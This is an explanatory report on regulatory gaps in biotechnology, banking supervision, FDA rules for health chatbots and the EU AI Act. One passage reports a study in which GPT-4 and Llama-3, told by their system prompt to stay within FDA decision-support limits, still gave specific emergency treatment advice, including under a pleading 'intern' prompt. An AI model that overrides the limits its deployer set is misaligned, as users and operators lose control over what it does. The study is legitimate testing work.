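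The department returned to its older procedures in stages between January and March 2025, according to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. Developers can again ask whether a plant is regulated, and the answer again depends on whether it involves plant-pest material. The groups that sued wanted closer oversight, but the ruling may have reduced it for some products. Scotts' bluegrass, for example, carries a thale cress gene that would hardly count as part of the grass's breeding pool, so the 2020 rules would probably have required a review that the older ones do not.

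### What defenders and critics make of it

The system's defenders can point to expert reviews and a long period without proven widespread harm. In 2015 the White House science office concluded that the system "effectively protects health and the environment", according to Food Business News' *G.M.O.s back in the spotlight*. The EPA wrote in 2007 that no report since 2001 had reliably linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C. This record is encouraging, but the agencies did not look very hard for harm. After StarLink, Taylor and Tick noted that the FDA had no field staff to routinely monitor engineered crops, and campaigners rather than the agencies found the corn in the taco shells.

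Some critics want more review and cite the bluegrass, while the biotechnology industry and many scientists want less review of changes they consider low-risk and cite the salmon. Both complaints arise because the agencies apply categories that Congress wrote for other things. In *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016), the White House admitted that the system could be "challenging, especially for small companies".

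In *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine expected the number and variety of new products to strain the agencies' staff and expertise, and thought some products might not fit clearly under any agency. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, created by Congress, urged lawmakers to have the agencies simplify the path to market and exempt familiar products. Its main worry was that American biotechnology would fall behind China's.

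### What carries over to AI

The precedent fits AI products that do one job. Software that looks for tumours in scans has a definite use, as seed does, and the agency responsible for that use can ask a specific question about it, as the EPA did about Cry9C.

The 1986 Framework assigned engineered products to agencies by use, with a lead agency for overlaps. A general-purpose model would fall under nearly all of those agencies at once. One office could be made to lead, but it would then oversee lending, medicine and schooling together, which is close to being a horizontal regulator. Approvals would also go out of date quickly, because AI developers change their models often. AquaBounty had to apply again when it moved production of its engineered salmon from a farm in Panama to one in Indiana.

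StarLink corn had only two important uses, food and feed, and the EPA still could not keep them apart. AI developers' terms of use may forbid some uses of a model, but they depend on the same kind of promise that StarLink growers signed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over the EPA because it can look for forbidden uses. It loses that advantage once it publishes the model's weights, because the model can then spread beyond its control, as StarLink did. By April 2001, at least 78 American seed companies had found StarLink's Cry9C protein in their seed.

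The history of the plant-pest rule supports Wang and colleagues' warning that companies can design around a technical rule. The rule covered most engineered crops in 1987, but by 2010 developers had tools that avoided it. Scotts avoided plant pests deliberately, whereas Yang simply used a better method, and the department had no authority over either product. Developers could likewise fall below a computation threshold for AI, either deliberately or by adopting better methods. This avoidance differs from a bank's choice between supervisors because no agency reviewed Scotts' grass.

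## Banks that could choose their supervisor

Scotts found a way to have no reviewer, while American banks have long had the milder option of switching supervisors. All banks file standard financial reports, and examiners rate them on the same five-point scale, so economists can measure what happens when a bank switches. Banking is therefore probably the best-measured case of forum shopping.

### How a charter decided the supervisor

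A bank operates under a charter, and the type of charter determines who examines it. Until 2011 there were four main possibilities.

| Charter | Main federal supervisor |
|---|---|
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) |
| State bank that joins the Federal Reserve System | Federal Reserve (the Fed), alongside the state regulator |
| State bank that does not join | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), alongside the state regulator |
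| Federal thrift, a savings institution that lends mostly on homes | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) |

The OCC, the OTS and the state regulators charged fees to the banks they examined, so they lost income when a bank left. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) gives two examples. Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, and the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When Chase Manhattan's successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

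In the 1970s Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Fed, feared that regulators would compete for banks by going easy on them, which he called a "competition for laxity". A bank could move only if the new regulator accepted it, but a regulator that wanted the bank's fees had a reason to accept.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

In November 2006 the mortgage lender Countrywide Financial confirmed that it would give up its national charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) called this a win for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It called the move a loss for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which had supervised the bank, and the Federal Reserve, which had supervised its parent company. The OTS supervised both from 12 March 2007. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said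 the thrift charter suited a business focused on property lending, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the government, gave a less flattering explanation. It found that Countrywide moved because the OCC was looking harder at property appraisals and the Fed disliked "option ARMs", adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that the debt grew (cited in Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, *Inconsistent Regulators*, 2013). Both explanations could be true. But Countrywide moved only months before the market for risky mortgages froze, so the OTS can hardly be responsible for most of the bad loans the company had already made.

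Washington Mutual had no need to move because it was already a thrift, the largest the OTS supervised. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, described the OTS's supervision of the bank to senators in *Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson* (2010). The OTS spent more than 31,000 hours examining the bank in 2007. Its examiners had criticised the bank's lending standards since at least 2003, and in 2005 they warned that the strong housing market might be hiding the credit risk. The bank had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers, and it made 73% of its option ARMs without documents proving the borrower's income.

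The OTS nevertheless rated Washington Mutual 2 out of 5, or "fundamentally sound", every year from 2001 to 2007. It accepted the managers' assurances that they would fix the problems, and it took no enforcement action over the bank's safety until 2008.

Washington Mutual's fees made up 12 to 15% of the OTS's budget (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*). When the federal regulators drafted joint guidance on risky mortgages in 2006, the OTS argued for weaker limits, using the bank's own figures on how much business it would lose. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, called the relationship a "clear conflict of interest" (InvestmentNews, *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*). The fees are a plausible motive but cannot be the whole explanation, because Thorson's office found that the OCC, too,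 had often spotted the warning signs at banks that later failed and had acted too late.

The FDIC would have had to repay Washington Mutual's insured depositors, so it had good reason to examine the bank itself. In 2006 the OTS limited the number of FDIC staff at the bank, denied them data and refused to let them join an examination. The FDIC could have taken enforcement action alone, but a senior official told the subcommittee that the other agencies would have seen this as an "act of war". Washington Mutual failed on 25 September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history. It held about $188 billion in deposits, and the insurance fund had about $45 billion. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank the same day, so the fund paid nothing.

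The fund lost $10.7 billion on IndyMac, a thrift that failed in July 2008. ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* describes how an OTS supervisor let IndyMac count $18 million received that May as if it had arrived by the end of March. Without that money, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking certain kinds of deposit. The backdating therefore kept the FDIC, which would bear the loss, from having a say. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) recounts that the backdating came to light after the FDIC's inspector general passed an auditor's document to the Treasury's inspector general, who then examined similar transactions at six thrifts.

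The OTS also supervised the parent companies of thrifts, which made it responsible for American International Group (AIG), a trillion-dollar insurance company that owned a small thrift with $1.1 billion in assets in 2010. The commission's final report listed AIG's success in "selecting a weak U.S. regulator" among the causes of its collapse, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The AIG unit at the centre of the trouble sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) had said that this unit was operating long before the agency took over supervision in 2000.

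The reply is partly fair, but the OTS had eight years to understand the unit. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the OTS told the New York Fed in August 2008 that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's access to cash, and the New York Fed disagreed. The government rescued AIG the next month.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, abolished the OTS and required the OCC to take over its work by 21 July 2011 (HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling of OTS*). Banks could still choose among the other supervisors, and many small banks reportedly moved from federal to state charters after the merger. In a 2025 Banking Dive article, *Making sense of the ‘crazy quilt’ of financial regulators*, the analyst Karen Petrou said attempts to merge the remaining agencies fail because individual institutions "want things the way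 they are".

### The same bank under two examiners

The OTS case suggests that some regulators were softer than others but does not prove it. A regulator might give good ratings because it is lenient or because sound banks choose it. Agarwal and colleagues separated these explanations by using a 1994 law under which most state-chartered banks in good condition alternate between federal and state examinations, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule, rather than the bank's choice or health, determines which regulator conducts each examination.

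The economists compared the ratings each bank received from federal and state examiners, who took turns, and allowed for changes that affected all banks in a given quarter. They had ratings for 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Because ratings rarely change, this gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. It is roughly equivalent to federal examiners rating one bank in ten a full point worse.

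Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal examiners' work. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when it was the federal examiners' turn, and some began to adjust their books in the two quarters before those examiners arrived. The true difference in strictness may therefore be larger than the difference in ratings.

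This does not establish which examiners were right, but Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence for the federal side. Banks that federal examiners had rated worse than state examiners did were more likely to get into severe trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap, which is fairly large for the sample, was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. They also found no sign that federal strictness reduced lending. But they concede that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero, since banks might avoid trouble by refusing every risky borrower. They do not claim to have shown that leniency caused the failures, and the published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) states only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective. One of the four economists worked at the New York Fed, which matters a little because the comparison favours federal examiners.

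The state examiners' leniency seems to have come mainly from concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones widened by about half. Poor training and inexperience also played a part. The study found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job there. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were, if anything, stricter.

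Most of this evidence concerns differences between regulators, and only one result bears directly on whether banks shop for a lenient regulator. States with more lenient examiners attracted more new banks, as one would expect if banks shop, but those states might also have attracted banks for other reasons.

The 1994 law allows a second comparison, because both regulators had previously examined these banks every year. When the regulators began alternating, the banks' ratings improved by about 0.08 points compared with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The law apparently reduced paperwork, as Congress intended, but it also halved how often the stricter regulator examined these banks.

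### When switching did no harm

Rosen, an economist at the Chicago Fed, counted 2,298 cases of banks changing their federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003. About one bank in ten switched at least once. A third of the switches followed mergers. He left these out of his main analysis because merging banks with different supervisors have to pick one.

The remaining banks generally did better after the move. Their return on assets rose by 0.091 percentage points, almost 10% of its earlier level, between the year before the move and five years after it. The gains came almost entirely from moves after 1991. The banks held somewhat less capital, but their risk of failure did not rise. Rosen concluded that the evidence did not fit a race to the bottom and that some of it pointed to useful competition.

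He gives two reasons why competition between regulators might help. First, a regulator gets the blame when a bank fails but little credit when it allows a good new idea, so a single regulator is likely to be too cautious. Second, some examiners want a "quiet life" supervising simple banks full of government bonds, which are easy to check, and a bank with sound but unusual loans may need to switch supervisors to get away from them. Rosen's earlier paper, *Is Three a Crowd* (2003), found evidence that banks did switch for this reason.

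With several regulators, one can permit something the others think too risky, and the others can learn from the result before they decide. This works well if a bad idea fails quickly. Option ARMs took years to fail because rising house prices let borrowers refinance. A regulator that judged them by their early profits would have wrongly concluded they were safe.

Rosen's data also end in 2003 and cover commercial banks, so they include neither the worst years of mortgage lending nor moves to the OTS such as Countrywide's. His findings are good evidence that a change of regulator is usually innocent. They are weaker evidence about the rare move by a very large lender, which can do more damage than hundreds of moves by small lenders. The option to switch can also matter when nobody uses it. In Senate testimony, McCoy (2009) argued that lenders' ability to switch charters had put pressure on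 both state and federal regulators to relax credit standards.

### Whether an AI developer can shop

Banks could shop for a supervisor because the law gave them a choice, a regulator had something to lose if they left, and the regulators shared too little information to correct one another.

AI developers have less legal choice of supervisor than banks do. No US agency issues charters to them, so they have no main supervisor to leave. Moving headquarters does not help much, because laws such as the EU AI Act apply based on where the customer is. Within the EU, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a developer cannot get a more lenient supervisor by moving from Paris to Dublin. It can keep a product out of Europe, but that costs far more than changing a charter.

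Developers have more freedom over what they sell and how they describe it. They can design around a rule, as Scotts did, or state a purpose that keeps a product out of an agency's field. They can also sell to a regulated firm instead of becoming one, as the credit unions' AI suppliers do, though those suppliers probably did so for other reasons. This makes shopping for a regulator harder to detect than in banking, where a change of charter leaves a dated record, because nobody can look up how a company would have described its chatbot under different rules.

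The fee motive is largely missing in AI, since no US agency depends on fees from model developers as the OTS depended on fees from Washington Mutual. Concern for jobs and investment could have a similar effect. Of the explanations Agarwal and colleagues tested for lenient state examiners, concern for the local economy was the strongest, and officials in a state that is home to a large AI company might share it. But that is an inference from banks, and in AI the pressure may fall more on governors and legislators than on examiners.

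Weak information sharing is the condition that AI meets most clearly. The FDIC at least knew which bank it wanted to examine and had a rating to dispute. Agencies that receive complaints about the same AI model may not know they share a problem. But sharing information would not be enough on its own. State and federal bank regulators had been arranging to share examination results since the 1980s, and they still rated the same banks differently.

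The evidence on AI is much thinner than the evidence on banks. American developers have no main supervisor to leave, so researchers cannot count switches as Rosen did for banks, and no regulators grade their models on a common scale. A company's threat to leave a state or country is also poor evidence, because a company can easily threaten to leave without doing so. Repeating the study of bank examiners for AI would require two regulators to take turns examining the same model under the same rules, on dates the developer had not chosen.

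## Medical advice from general-purpose chatbots

Under American law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what the company intends it to do. The maker of a health product may therefore be able to avoid the FDA just by describing the product differently, whereas a bank has to change its charter to get a different supervisor. General-purpose chatbots are awkward for the FDA to regulate, despite its deep medical expertise, because people ask them medical questions even though their developers do not sell them as medical products.

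### How the FDA decides what counts as a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. Software that examines a photo of a mole and reports whether it is malignant meets this definition, but a phone's photo album does not.

The FDA can look beyond a company's description of a product to decide its intended use. The legal test, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, is the company's "objective intent", which officials can infer from advertising, the product's design and how the company distributes it. They can also consider that people use the product, with the company's knowledge, for something it is neither labelled nor advertised for. If doctors use an authorised or exempt device in a new way, the company's knowledge of this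 is not enough by itself to prove a new intended use. That protection does not cover a chatbot that the FDA has never authorised.

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A software function that supports clinicians is not a device if it meets all four criteria below. The examples come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
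|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses one blood-glucose result from a patient's record | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Works with medical information about a patient, or with other accepted medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses a file of genetic variants from a DNA sequencer |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Gives a doctor a ranked list of arthritis treatments | Calculates a patient's own insulin dose |
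| Lets the professional check the basis for the recommendation | Names the guideline and patient data behind a list of kidney treatments | Ranks depression treatments without providing the studies |

The exclusion exists because a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can catch a mistake. The FDA does not extend it to emergencies, because a doctor would not have time to check the basis. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

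Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for the exclusion. A program that shows doctors which drugs interact is not a device, but the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as one. The agency may still choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low.

The FDA relaxed its policy in January 2026. Software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, such as one particular antibiotic, normally fails the third criterion. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Critics of the 2022 policy, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

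Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the change and a new wellness policy as a way to cut unnecessary regulation of AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without asking for public comment. Both documents are nonbinding, so a company can take another approach if it complies with the statute.

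### The wellness policy

The 2016 act also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA's policy goes further by declining to enforce the agency's rules against low-risk software that relates a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

A few words in a company's claim can determine whether its software falls under the FDA's *General Wellness* policy (2026). Under the policy, a company may sell software that tracks sleep and exercise and claim that this "may help living well with anxiety", but not that the software "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

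A wellness product must also be low-risk. The FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The last criterion might cover the main danger of a chatbot, which is that someone believes a wrong answer, but the agency's examples are mostly physical hazards such as sunlamps, implants and lasers.

Even if a company calls its product a wellness product, it falls outside the policy if it offers guidance on treatment, or if the company intends people to use its output to decide a dose of medicine.

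### One insulin dose from four products

Suppose a woman with diabetes is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. Her doctor has told her that one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers her blood glucose by 30 mg/dL. Her glucose is 180 mg/dL and her target is 120. She needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units for the meal and (180 − 120) ÷ 30 = 2 units to lower her glucose, 8 units in total. Four products could do this calculation.

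| How the company describes the product | Position under FDA policy |
|---|---|
| An insulin calculator for people with diabetes | A device, and very close to one of the FDA's own examples |
| An insulin calculator for doctors | Probably a device, because the FDA treats this kind of dose as a time-critical decision |
| A wellness app for living well with type 2 diabetes | Outside enforcement, but only if it does not give a dose |
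| A general assistant, not intended for diagnosis or treatment | The FDA does not currently review it |

The chatbot gives the same answer as the calculator, and a wrong answer from either would be equally dangerous. If the chatbot assumed that one unit covered 5 grams of carbohydrate, it would recommend 14 units. By the same arithmetic, the six extra units would lower her glucose by another 180 mg/dL from a target of only 120, and she could lose consciousness or die. The FDA requires the calculator's maker, but not the chatbot's developer, to show that it has dealt with mistakes like this.

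### Avoiding a regulator by stating a purpose

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School, 2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not settle whether the product is a medical device. They say that OpenAI knows people ask for medical advice, and that a product without safeguards to stop them is in effect designed to give it.

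The point about knowledge is strong, since OpenAI publishes the number of people who bring it health questions. The point about design is weaker, because leaving out a restriction is not the same as building a product for a purpose, and the same reasoning might classify a search engine as a medical device. However, ChatGPT Health can read someone's medical records before it answers, which a search engine does not usually do.

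Martin and Peile suspect that OpenAI wrote the disclaimer to get around the definition of a device. It may also be sincere, because a company can want its users to see a doctor. Outsiders cannot easily tell, which makes this kind of avoidance hard to identify. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the same mismatch among general-purpose models more widely, with developers disclaiming clinical use while the public increasingly relies on the models for health decisions.

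Other companies avoid FDA review by choosing what to build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many firms concentrate on administrative work until the FDA explains what it will require. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature did not need FDA review.

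The FDA could probably treat at least some health chatbots as devices but has chosen not to, whereas the Agriculture Department concluded that its plant-pest rules did not cover Scotts' engineered bluegrass. Forcing the FDA to change its mind would be hard. In the early 1980s, death-row prisoners asked the courts to make the agency act against states that used drugs for executions, a purpose it had never approved. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The FDA may therefore have the power to regulate health chatbots but no enforceable duty to do so, which leaves a gap in oversight.

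### A test of whether chatbots can stay unregulated

A developer might try to keep a model outside the device rules by instructing it to give only general support. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether this works. The percentages below come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in March 2025.

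The study used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The prompt told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that, because the FDA had not authorised it, it could support a professional's judgement but not replace it. The prompt added that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break this rule, especially in an emergency.

Each model then received three requests. The first was about preventive care, and the second was about one of five emergencies (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). In the third, the user pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each scenario five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request.

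| Request | Device-like answers, GPT-4 | Device-like answers, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| The intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

Llama-3's score on preventive care slightly overstates how well it followed the rule, because in four runs it began to give a device-like answer and then replaced the text with a refusal. The researchers intended the intern's plea to elicit violations, but it produced fewer than the plain emergency question.

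In the published study, the researchers also gave the models examples of acceptable answers. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the models still gave device-like advice whether they had seen one example or several.

This is good evidence that a written instruction did not keep these two models within the FDA's limits. The evidence about exact rates is much weaker, because the 25 responses came from only five cases. Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The FDA's 2026 changes would probably not have altered the main result, since software for emergencies still does not qualify for the exclusion.

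The study rated all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but its own examples cast doubt on that rating. Its table lists "give aspirin" as Llama-3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin does nothing for an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding, which doctors need a brain scan to rule out. Either the table contains a mistake or the reviewers were too lenient.

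Some of the answers that the instructions prohibited were what a bystander would need. GPT-4 recommended calling emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that advice, so staying within the FDA's limits does not by itself make a model safe.

Weissman sees three options. Developers could find better ways to keep a model to its approved use. Regulators could authorise a model for general decision support, or set different rules for clinicians and bystanders. He thinks general authorisation might be easier than restricting the model, but says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

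The third option also has a problem, because a chatbot may be unable to distinguish professionals from laypeople. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes how language-model applications can give clinical guidance to both.

### What the FDA has done since 2024

The FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI in November 2024 and about its use in mental health in November 2025. At the second meeting, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for their mental health. Experts also called for a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, according to Mondaq's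 *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI*.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI. It had given its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review without authorising the product, to a handful of generative tools, such as one that drafts chest X-ray reports.

The FDA has also started a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The pilot resembles the drone exemptions that the FAA granted before it had a general rule, and it could give the FDA evidence that no laboratory test would provide.

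The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, proposes judging risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Software that produces a leaflet about hay fever would rank low on both, while software that orders chemotherapy would rank high.

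The paper also borrows from how the medical profession assesses doctors. Doctors pass exams and work under supervision, and the public can see some of their record. The FDA suggests a similar "competency-based" approach for generative AI because its possible inputs and outputs, like a doctor's possible patients, are too numerous to test. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored the product closely afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions for the public.

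The FDA would still evaluate the finished device rather than the model inside it. But a model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model, and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to how a gel capsule maker can tell the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. It would still give a sector agency information about the underlying model.

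The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices does not address when a generative AI function counts as a device, which is the most important question for chatbots. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue and says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

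The FDA also explicitly left open whether it would need new legal powers. Some lawyers doubt that it has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. U.S. states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, but a chatbot that acts like a doctor fits neither system well.

Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of people and organisations had sent comments by November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA not to apply them to software that is not legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to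 be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools.

### The trade regulator and the states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots, which act as a friend or confidant, and how they limit harm to children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study, so the FTC did not have to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

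The FTC has general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a company whose chatbot falsely claimed to be a licensed therapist. It would have a harder case if the chatbot made no such claim but gave bad advice.

Several states have passed laws on AI therapy. Illinois banned it in August 2025 unless a licensed professional provides the service, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as paperwork but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist. Nevada had already forbidden companies to claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but imposes duties such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

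These laws regulate the service rather than the device, so they do not depend on the FDA's definition, but they still depend partly on how a company describes its product. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy", and a company could try to fit a general chatbot into that exemption. Someone who tells the chatbot about a panic attack may get much the same conversation however the company describes it.

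Martin and Peile counted more than 200 statutes in 48 states, mostly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. The future of these statutes is uncertain because a December 2025 executive order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

### Whether chatbots should stay outside the device rules

In January 2026, Makary defended the FDA's restraint, saying the agency was "not going to outrun that lion" if something only provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA Limits Regulations on Non-Medical Grade Wearable Fitness Devices* (2026). He did not think one inaccurate result should shut a product down, but he wanted the FDA to guard against major safety concerns.

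There is a reasonable case for leaving general-purpose chatbots outside FDA review. Medical textbooks and search engines have answered health questions for years without it. A doctor who uses a chatbot can reject its advice and remains responsible for the patient. Someone without a doctor may have only a search engine as an alternative, or nothing at all. The Chamber of Commerce also expects generative AI devices to expand care in underserved communities.

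The FDA usually authorises a device for a specific use, which would also be hard to do for a general chatbot. If the agency declared ChatGPT an unauthorised device, OpenAI's quickest response might be to make it refuse medical questions, including the ones about naloxone.

Critics reply that a chatbot, unlike a textbook, tailors its answer to the person asking, sometimes using their records, so the answer looks like a judgement about that person. Its accuracy also depends on how well people describe their symptoms. Martin and Peile worry most about false reassurance, especially for poorer users who have a financial reason to believe they don't need a doctor. The argument about access can therefore support either side.

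The claim that chatbots give misleading medical advice "nearly 50 percent of the time" comes with no explanation of which chatbots or questions produced the figure, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

The FDA's reasoning is an argument against where it now draws the line between regulated and unregulated software. The agency exempts some software for clinicians because they can check its recommendations, and it worries that even they will trust a computer too much. Patients are less able to check. Yet a patient can get an insulin dose from a chatbot that no regulator has reviewed, while a company selling the same calculation to doctors would probably need authorisation. The difference in treatment also gives makers of specialised tools a reason to be vaguer about what their products do.

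If most people who ask a chatbot for medical advice would otherwise have seen a doctor, the present line is hard to defend. But if most would have used a search engine or done nothing, strict regulation might hurt more people than it protected. Neither Makary nor his critics offer figures on this. The alternative probably depends on the problem, since people are more likely to go without a doctor for a lingering cough than for an unconscious friend.

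### What a law for all AI could add

An AI-wide law could place duties on developers regardless of the purpose they state for a model. It could require them to test models for foreseeable uses, including medical ones, and to report serious mistakes to a public body. It could also make the FDA's voluntary file on models compulsory and require developers to tell device makers when a model changes. A mistake about insulin in a hospital's software might then lead to a correction in a consumer chatbot built on the same model.

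Such a law could also reach problems outside the FDA's mandate. The main US health privacy law covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, but generally not an AI company to which a patient uploads her own records.

But a general AI office would need clinicians to choose its medical test questions, like the evaluator in the dialysis example, and to decide how cautious a chatbot should be. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would miss very few strokes, but it would fill emergency departments with people who only needed water and sleep. To set a sensible threshold, officials would have to know how often a headache means a stroke, which other symptoms make one more likely, and how much harm a few hours' delay would do. European law deals with this partly by linking the EU AI Act to the existing rules on medical devices.

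## The EU AI Act: one law, many enforcers

Software that calculates insulin doses is a medical device in Europe too, and a chatbot whose developer disclaims any medical purpose probably isn't. The chatbot's developer still has legal duties, because the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI. Only the European Commission enforces the rules on models. National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses, and many of them supervised banks, medicines or railways before the Act existed.

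The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces the original text. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act. It took effect six days before the rules on high-risk uses were due to apply.

### What the developer of a model must do

Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties:

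- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the authorities on request
- tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A developer that publishes its model's weights under an open licence is exempt from the first two, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

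A model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. It must also test the model by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

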